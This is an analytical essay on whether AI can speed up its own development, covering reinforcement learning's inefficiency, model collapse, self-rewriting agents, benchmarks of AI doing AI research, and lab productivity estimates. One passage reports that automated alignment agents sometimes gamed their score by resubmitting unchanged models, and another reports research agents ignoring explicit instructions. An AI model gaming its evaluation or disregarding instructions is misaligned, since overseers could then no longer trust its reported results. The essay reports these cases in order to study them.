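Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computation for what it teaches a model. When a model learns to predict text, it gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write tens of thousands of tokens before it receives a mark, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when the model succeeds half of the time. At a success rate of 1%, a mark carries an average of 0.08 bits, because failure is the expected result. If each attempt takes 20,000 tokens, the model then gets an average of one bit for every 250,000 tokens it writes.

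Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used OpenAI's published results on reasoning models and found that a developer typically needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computation when the model is used.

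Another version of the essay, *How well does RL scale*, extends this to the steps between GPT models. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied training compute by about 100. Two earlier estimates suggest that using about 1,000 times as much computation when running a model brings a similar gain. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as that, one such step would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord expected increases this large to become impractical soon. Most further gains would then require models to reason at greater length, which costs money every time someone uses them.

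This would weaken a self-improvement loop. In the growth models, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If each improvement also makes the researchers think for longer, the same chips may run fewer of them.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so a model that is expensive to run may soon be cheap. It adds that the data are too thin for firm conclusions about how reinforcement learning scales. Mathematically, low information can explain slow scaling only if reinforcement learning yields less information for the same compute as training goes on, for example because attempts grow longer. If it always yielded a ten-thousandth as much information as text prediction, it would start at a disadvantage, but a tenfold increase in compute would still produce the same improvement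 as before. Some bits also matter more than others, since learning that a proof works may be more useful than thousands of bits about an author's choice of words.

Ord's argument is convincing about the cost of reinforcement learning but less so about when progress will slow. METR's estimate from November 2026 shows no slowdown yet, although that could be because laboratories have found better methods or spent more than he expected.

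### Model collapse and the value of a check

A lab can also have its current model write training data for the next one. At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop" of this kind, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Without safeguards, the same procedure can make models worse, an effect Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called model collapse.

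Model collapse starts with the loss of rare items. An expression that accounts for one in 1,000 items has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 1,000. A model that learns only from that sample may never produce the expression, in which case later models trained only on its output can't learn it either. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a simple mathematical case from Shumailov and colleagues, in which each generation estimates a bell curve from samples of the previous generation's curve. The variance, or spread, of the curve eventually shrinks to zero, so that every sample is identical. With 100 samples per generation and the usual maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation and halves in about 69 generations.

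These results depend on each generation's output replacing the earlier data, but laboratories have no reason to discard their human-written text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that replacing the original data led toward collapse, while adding each generation's output to it avoided collapse across several model sizes and designs. In a simplified mathematical model, keeping the earlier data holds the error below a fixed limit however many generations follow. Some other researchers cited in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* found that collapse can persist even in mixed data, or argued that accumulation only delays it, in which case each generation may need fresh data from the real world.

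Model collapse is therefore a poor argument that AI progress must soon reverse. But preventing collapse isn't enough for a chain reaction, because a limit on the error only stops models from getting steadily worse. A model trained only on unfiltered samples of its predecessor's output gets no new information about which answers are right.

An external check can supply that information. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 10,000 problems. If it tries each problem once and its successor trains on all the answers, about 99% of the training data is wrong. If a reliable program first removes the wrong answers, about 100 correct solutions remain, and each shows the successor how to solve a problem that the first model usually gets wrong. More attempts would provide more solutions.

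Such a teacher could matter a great deal, because Yue and colleagues found that learning from a stronger model adds ability. A small model that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given. The world's best model has no stronger model to learn from, but it could attempt a problem many times and learn from its successful answers. This would produce a lasting loop only if learning those solutions also made harder problems solvable. In the main experiments by Yue and colleagues, the range of solvable problems shrank instead.

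The check also has to be much more reliable than the model. If the program in the example wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, it lets through 99 of them along with the 100 good ones, so about half of the training data is wrong. This is a serious problem in subjects where the only judge is another language model. Even a perfect check doesn't preserve variety. If the model finds one kind of solution far more often than another, the common kind will dominate the data, and the rare kind may disappear over several generations.

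### Systems that rewrite their own code

A model can also try to improve the programs that surround it or the algorithms that train it. The oldest detailed proposal is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code after proving that the change would help. Nobody has built a practical one, because such proofs are almost never possible for real AI systems. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), language models have made it feasible to test whether a change helps instead of proving it.

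*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent studies its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code. Because weaker agents stay in the archive, a change that lowers performance at first can still lead to a better agent later.

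*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier system, in which people wrote the fixed procedure for choosing what an agent should improve. A hyperagent can rewrite this procedure as well as change how it does its tasks.

In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a Google DeepMind system of the same name that improves other programs. People supply a working program, mark the parts the system may change, and write a function that scores the results. Language models then propose edits, and the system keeps the best programs as starting points for more edits.

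| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed | Number of rounds | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own tools and way of working | The language model, the tests and the rules for choosing agents from the archive | 80 | From 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, two coding benchmarks |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the procedure for finding improvements | The same in the main experiments | 80 for coding, 100 for other tasks | From 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot; from 0.06 to 0.37 on designing rewards for a simulated robot |
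| AlphaEvolve, applied to Gemini | Part of the code used to train Gemini | The language models and the scoring function | Many edits, but one reported improvement to Gemini's training | 1% less training time |

None of these systems changed the weights of the model that proposed the changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, improved how its agent views and edits files, and had it make several attempts and choose the best. These improvements can be large, like the harness gains on ARC-AGI-3, and they carried over to a newer model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%. A laboratory could therefore keep such improvements when it trains a successor.

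The starting agents were deliberately simple, which left many easy improvements to find. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine was about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent, but worse than the best commercial ones. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The line of agents leading to the best one was much shorter than the 80 rounds, because many agents were side branches and the system worked on two at a time.

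Self-modification helped sustain the gains. When Zhang and colleagues used the original agent to write every change, progress was good at first but quickly tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is evidence of feedback, since better agents made better changes, but it doesn't show that each gain was larger than the last. Nobody knows whether the full system would also have levelled off in a longer run.

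Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether a system can get better at making improvements. They asked hyperagents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing robot rewards to build agents for grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the improvement procedure unchanged during this test, so that only what the hyperagents had already learned could help. In 50 rounds, the original hyperagent typically made no progress, while the evolved ones improved the graders substantially. The evolved hyperagents had developed general methods such as keeping a lasting memory and tracking which changes had worked.

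This is some of the best public evidence of recursive improvement in the broad sense, but it covers only the first step, from a procedure that hardly worked to one that did. Some of the progress came from fixing the format of the original grader's answers, which had caused it to score zero. To estimate feedback strength, researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations and see whether each generation gained more or less than the last. On coding, hyperagents gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, even though they could change more of themselves. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

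*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, which makes sense for a long-running loop because the agent with the best score today may not produce the best descendants. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task.

### How far AlphaEvolve closes the loop

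AlphaEvolve has made discoveries that people had missed. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's method for this case in 56 years. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. It does better when the underlying language model is better, which is a necessary condition for a self-improvement loop.

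Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's code 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Both improvements are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but the direct feedback from faster training is very small. If the efficiency of AI algorithms triples every year, as in the rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, ordinary progress brings a 1% gain about every three days.

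This kind of gain can run out quickly. If making the code 23% faster saved 1% of training time, the code took up only about 5% of that time. Even cutting its running time to zero would save only about 5%, so AlphaEvolve would have to improve other parts of the training process for larger savings.

One year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported much wider use. AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips, and in two days it found better rules for managing a computer's cache, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. Google DeepMind gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it is unclear whether the gains from one model generation to the next are growing or shrinking. Klarna's much larger gain suggests that less optimised code has more room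 for improvement, and if so, the laboratories that have already done the most optimisation may gain the least.

### Why checkable work improves fastest

All of these methods depend on a quick and reliable way to score results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists signals that training can use, including correct answers, passed tests, valid proofs and scores from a simulator. Most of these are easy to get in mathematics and programming. Developers can use the same test to reward a model during training, filter the data it writes for its successor, and choose between thousands of versions of an algorithm. Writing and management have no comparable signal, so progress there depends much more on people's judgement.

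A program can check parts of AI research in this way, for example by measuring whether code runs faster, whether a model predicts text better or whether a new design scores higher on a benchmark. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers had AlphaEvolve test about 2,500 designs for a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals. AlphaEvolve independently found designs similar to one the researchers had been using.

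The researchers still had to build the test environment, remove bottlenecks in computing and work out why the designs did worse on new data than on the score that AlphaEvolve was optimising. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve in mathematics spent many months finding out which goals and scores would lead it to valid results, and much of the difficult work had moved from solving the problem to defining success.

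The compute needed to test each candidate also matters. According to Novikov and colleagues, spending about 100 compute-hours per candidate can be practical for AlphaEvolve. That is plenty for testing a small model or a piece of code. But a change that helps only in a full-scale model may need a training run of several months to test, and no laboratory can do that thousands of times. Researchers can test changes on small models instead, but improvements in small models may not carry over to large ones.

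Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that the research AI can automate is too narrow for a fast takeoff. He says agents are good at improving one number, whereas the best researchers get many ideas to work together. A model that predicts text better is not always more useful, and gains from the last stages of training can easily damage its other abilities. Lambert expects AI to take over engineering and then basic model research, but doubts that this will produce the next major change in method. Charles Foster of METR made a similar point to the publication Transformer, saying that METR's research tasks were very different from real AI research because they were self-contained and easy to check.

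Lambert is right that a single score is a poor substitute for a better model, but AlphaEvolve can already optimise several scores at once, and people's recorded judgements can make some fuzzy work checkable. Zhang and colleagues had hyperagents predict whether conferences would accept papers, a question with no objective answer, and scored them against the conferences' past decisions. The best agents typically predicted 71% of the decisions correctly, compared with 63% for an agent that people had designed. However, a system scored this way learns to agree with past reviewers, even when they rejected a good idea because it was unusual.

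There is no good measurement of how much AI research a program can check, but that share could limit how much AI speeds up research. If the checkable share of the work is c, and AI does that share instantly while people do the rest at their old pace, research becomes 1/(1 − c) times as fast. That is twice as fast when c is 50% and ten times as fast when c is 90%. As in Tadepalli's model, a runaway would need AI's share to keep rising, so AI would have to help decide what to measure and whether to believe the result, which people do now.

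## Controlled tests of AI systems doing AI research

Researchers have tested AI systems on research tasks ranging from speeding up a program to answering questions that experts were still writing papers about. Models do very well when someone else has set the goal and decided how to score the results. On open questions, they have so far been able to do the engineering but not the research.

### Speeding up training code

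Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. The model repeatedly edits, runs and times the code, and the program must still pass every correctness check. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

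In less than a year, Claude went from slightly below a good day's human work to far above it. The factor of 52 is less informative by itself, because it depends on how inefficient the original program was. Anthropic also warns against reading it as a speedup in real training. The human figure covers at most one working day, and a person with a month might get much further.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, they cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes over 82 successive improvements. METR (2026) gave AI agents the program from record 78, which took about 86 seconds to train the model, and compared what the agents and human contributors achieved for the same money.

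METR very roughly estimates that people need about $2,500 of labour to make training 1% faster. After more than $10,000 of spending, Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people become better value than the agent, and put it between zero and $3,000 for these models.

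An agent that beats people on a budget of $1,000 may not beat them on $10,000 if it is simply run ten times. METR compares the agent to an apple-picker who can reach only some of the apples. It picks faster than a person at first, but a second agent of the same kind can reach only the same apples, which are already gone. The number of reachable improvements left probably explains much of the difference between a 52-fold speedup on Anthropic's program and a 1.5% speedup on one that people had already made more than 30 times as fast.

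Newer models can find harder improvements. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the AI company Prime Intellect's report on its own test, covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the contest about optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. The published scores imply that Fable 5 had closed about 41% after 24 hours, so about half of its progress came during the rest of its nearly nine-day run. No model matched the human record, but the best one kept finding improvements for much longer than METR's agents had.

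A limited-budget version of the speedrun was one of five tasks in METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. Another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments, which a program can't score by timing the result. METR (2026) used these tasks to help assess whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. The scores bear mostly on the first question, and even a high score wouldn't settle it, because tuning a small program is only one part of research.

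METR, which had ten working days of access to the model, called the evaluation preliminary. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The conditions were stricter for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published. METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research.

### Automated alignment researchers

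Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. It gives an agent more freedom than code optimisation does, because the agent can choose among many training methods. In an Anthropic project from April 2026, agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using computing power that cost about $18,000. Anthropic says that the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and that people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

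*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour. These included deception, making up facts, and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. For each behaviour, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to fix it in a small open model.

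An agent began each attempt by reading a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results. It then proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing its results, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the trained model had closed on each of three to five benchmarks. The overall score was the geometric mean of these measurements, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. The program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

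For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

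Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, which is most of what the agents did. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods for each behaviour, compared with about four human ideas. Benchmark scores contain random error, so the best of many scores is likely to be too high. If all the methods were equally good, the highest of 150 scores would on average be more than 2.5 standard deviations too high, compared with about one for the highest of four. A fairer test would let the people use the same chip and scoring program for the same 48 hours. The study is good evidence that agents can search cheaply through many methods, but it can't show that they are better researchers.

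A second experiment shows more about what the agents still need from people. Chen and colleagues told the agents to start from a human idea in 30 new runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, but all of the agents had read the same human research and mostly followed it. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on a single published approach.

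People had also set up each problem as a search by deciding which behaviours mattered and how to measure them. These decisions affected the results, since the improvement didn't generalise when the agents optimised against only one benchmark.

One part of the study resembles a small self-improvement loop. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the early version's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. A self-improvement loop needs models that can improve stronger ones, but Sonnet improved the stronger model's behaviour, not its abilities. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the 65% was the score the search was trying to maximise.

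The agents sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues found and excluded 39 such cases among 1,601 proposed methods. In most of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. The rate was low, but the setting had clear rules and automatic checks. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about honest mistakes in work that nobody can score. If neither people nor other agents can spot a systematic error, a laboratory may become confident in a wrong result.

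### Unpublished research questions

Before 2026, the main way to test AI on open-ended research was to submit its papers to conferences. In 2025, for example, one of three papers by Sakana's AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. But conference review is an unreliable test. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

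*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a different design, called a shadow evaluation. The researchers gave an AI agent the research questions of two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026. The papers were not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers or remember them from training. Members of the original teams then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

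One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data can handle. The original researchers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness and had $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for chips, its own computer and full access to the web. It could also start helper agents and send drafts to several AI reviewers. The agents had five days, but Kirgis and colleagues added a sixth because the agents had submitted papers that they themselves rated below the standard for acceptance. The only other human interventions were a bug fix in the harness and a request for more readable papers.

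The original researchers rejected both:

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents could do the engineering. They repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature well. Of the 11 collaborators who had answered a survey question about this beforehand, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant cheating, and the agents readily dropped attractive claims that their own experiments contradicted.

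The agents' early hypotheses resembled those of the original researchers, but the agents dropped them too readily when they failed tests on small datasets, many of which the agents had made up or picked by hand. The agent working on tables tried a few of a model's internal signals, found nothing useful and concluded that no such signal would work. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.

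Criticism didn't help the agents much. In fifteen rounds of review, a helper agent never judged a draft good enough to accept, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed a different experiment. They could have run one, since each finished with more than half of its model credits unspent. They also ignored explicit instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

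Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex, the harness OpenAI designed for it, to check whether the model or the harness had caused the failures. They kept the same time and budget, and nearly all of the failures were the same.

Two questions are still very few, since an agent that succeeded on half of such projects would fail on both a quarter of the time. This is less of a worry because neither paper was graded as close to succeeding. The graders may also have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and each had spent months on a different approach to the same question. However, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. A bigger gap in the design is that no skilled outsiders attempted the questions in six days, so it is unclear how well people would have done under the same conditions.

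The weakness seems to remain in the stronger models released since then. In the November tests by Kinniment and colleagues, newer models still couldn't design a useful AI evaluation.

### Trials with human programmers

All of these tests measure AI working mostly alone, but in 2026 people working with AI do most AI research. No laboratory has published a randomised trial of how much AI helps people do AI research. The closest evidence comes from METR's trials with experienced open-source programmers, who listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for each task.

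| Participants | Start of trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | February 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten developers from the original group | August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR called the original slowdown surprising, in an abstract quoted by Willison (2025), and sceptics of AI's usefulness often cite it. The result is now out of date because it concerns tools from early 2025, before most programmers had agents that could run code by themselves. The follow-up results suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero effect, and METR (2026) considers the data unreliable.

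The method stopped working because programmers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to join a study that required them to do half their tasks without it, especially as METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

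Such choices can hide a large effect. Suppose half of a programmer's tasks take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it, while the rest take 20 hours either way. If she submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial shows no benefit, even though AI cuts her total working time by 45%. The original trial already had this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

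Timing also became harder, because people worked on other things while their agents were running. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analyst tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions deliberately favourable to AI, and estimated a speedup of about 20%. That is far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, but the trial used older tools and probably missed the people who benefit most. The experiments therefore neither confirm nor refute the large gains reported inside the laboratories. METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials, as well as trials with fixed tasks so that participants can't choose which ones to leave out.

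### Whether a loop needs open research

Anthropic argues that AI can greatly accelerate its own development even if it lacks good research judgement. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, progress mostly comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If choosing directions is only 5% of the work and AI does the rest, people could direct up to 20 times as many projects.

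That calculation assumes that the projects cost nothing to run and that people can keep finding good ones. In METR's speedrun tests, experiments accounted for roughly 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the harness was wasteful. Most of the cost would therefore have remained even if the AI labour had been free. Kirgis and colleagues add that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

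A loop in the broad sense doesn't need AI to do open research. METR found in November that most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from people using AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It is more doubtful that the loop can sustain itself on scored work. Agents eventually run out of improvements they can find in any one program, so someone has to keep supplying new problems and good ways to score them. One good benchmark can give agents thousands of hours of work, which makes benchmark designers much more productive but also makes the loop depend on them. This dependence may grow as the problems get harder. The alignment agents could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train, but some failures appear only after a model has worked for days.

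Models might also acquire research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone off course and asked models what they would do next. Another model, which could see how each session turned out, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the human's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But because these moments were chosen for the researchers' mistakes, a model that always proposed something different would do well. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

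The shadow evaluations suggest a way to train this judgement. The AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the experts later criticised, though the agents couldn't fix them. If such reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning, which would make open research partly checkable. But both papers were bad, so the reviewers may reject everything. An inexpensive test would be to give them a mixture of strong and weak papers.

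## What the laboratories report about AI's share of their research

Unlike outside testers, the laboratories can observe people and AI systems working together on the next model. Anthropic and OpenAI published several measures of this work in 2026:

| Measure | Earlier value | Later value | How the company gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | More than 80%, May 2026 | Counting merged code |
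| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Baseline, 2024 | 8 times the baseline, second quarter of 2026 | Counting lines |
| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 | A Claude model judges whether the agent clearly succeeded without corrections |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic's own models rate the work |
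| OpenAI agents' unaided success on research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 | Internal estimate |
| The same for tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13%, March 2026 | 35%, October 2026 | Internal estimate |

The first three come from Anthropic's June document and the fourth from a post it published in September. The last two come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November update on how agents have changed its work.

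OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to measure, and both have a lot of money at stake. They sell coding agents, so a report that agents have transformed their research is also an advertisement for those products. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days away from its stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The companies also have a reason not to exaggerate, since claims of rapid self-improvement invite regulation, and both published some unflattering results. Even if every figure is accurate, none directly measures the speed of research.

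### From lines of code to research speed

The share of code that AI writes is the weakest of these measures. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. But months later, there was still no clear evidence that AI helped engineers.

AI's share of a company's code doesn't even show whether the company is producing more of it. The share is 80% if engineers write as much as before and AI writes four times that amount, which makes total output five times as high. It is also 80% if engineers hand over 80% of their old work to AI and produce nothing extra, which leaves output unchanged.

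Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer rules out the second case there. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this figure in 2026 to estimate uplift. He starts from a standard economic formula with two inputs, code and everything else a researcher does:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β),

where β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. Kwa sets β at 0.5 and assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work at all. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8^0.5, or 2.83. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because extra code is worth less and less without extra ideas and analysis to go with it.

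This formula assumes one particular degree to which code can replace other work. Economists measure that degree by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the formula above. Kwa shows that changing it makes surprisingly little difference:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent on coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
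| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (code replaces other work well) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend the time they save on that other work. Producing eight times as much code in fewer hours requires extremely fast coding, which frees up a lot of time. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of the day coding, so a much smaller speedup explains the same output. By what Kwa calls a mathematical coincidence, the two effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises about 7.4 times, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

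The estimate is much more sensitive to β. In the basic formula, uplift is exactly 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and about 1.7 if they spent a quarter. Kwa says a β of 0.5 is roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, but that a more thorough analysis should vary β.

He also considers the possibility that AI helps less with high-stakes code. If the speedup there is only the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

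### Objections to Kwa's estimate

The most measurable objection is that AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa uses a central value of 1.83, which he calls sketchy. Dividing by it reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase in output per person to about 4.4-fold, and uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. He replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent rise, because AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the baseline. Output then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times the baseline over the next two quarters. This is a good reply if the newer models are no wordier than the older ones, but Kwa admits that code could become more bloated as researchers stop having time to read it.

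AI also makes it easy to write code that has little value. At METR, people now build diagrams of the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. At Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. Anthropic cites the project as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, which suggests that the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. Counting them as four years of output would overstate the gain.

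Kwa's model allows for some of this by assigning diminishing value to extra code. But it assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps research, when they may instead write more code because writing it with AI is fun.

Other errors could make his estimate too low. If AI also made the other half of the job 1.3 times as productive, uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, and he thinks the true figure is probably above 2. He presents this as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with, and says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did. His calculation makes a twofold uplift plausible, but the first two objections together could easily mean the true figure is lower.

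Even a correct figure for uplift overstates how much faster the laboratory as a whole progresses, since research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a rule suggested by Greenblatt:

speed of research = uplift^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45.

Without extra compute, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and an uplift of about 3.5 is needed to double the speed. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's progress.

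Compute is tripling every year. Under the same rule, that makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year without help from AI. If a laboratory had eight times the compute in two years and an uplift of 3.5, its research would be 5.1 times as fast, and more of the gain would come from the chips than from AI assistance.

### What staff think AI adds

Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams in March 2026, and their median estimate of the gain from Claude Mythos Preview was fourfold. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude much of the low-value extra work. Anthropic finds the estimate plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower. For a later internal model, staff estimates rose to about twelvefold.

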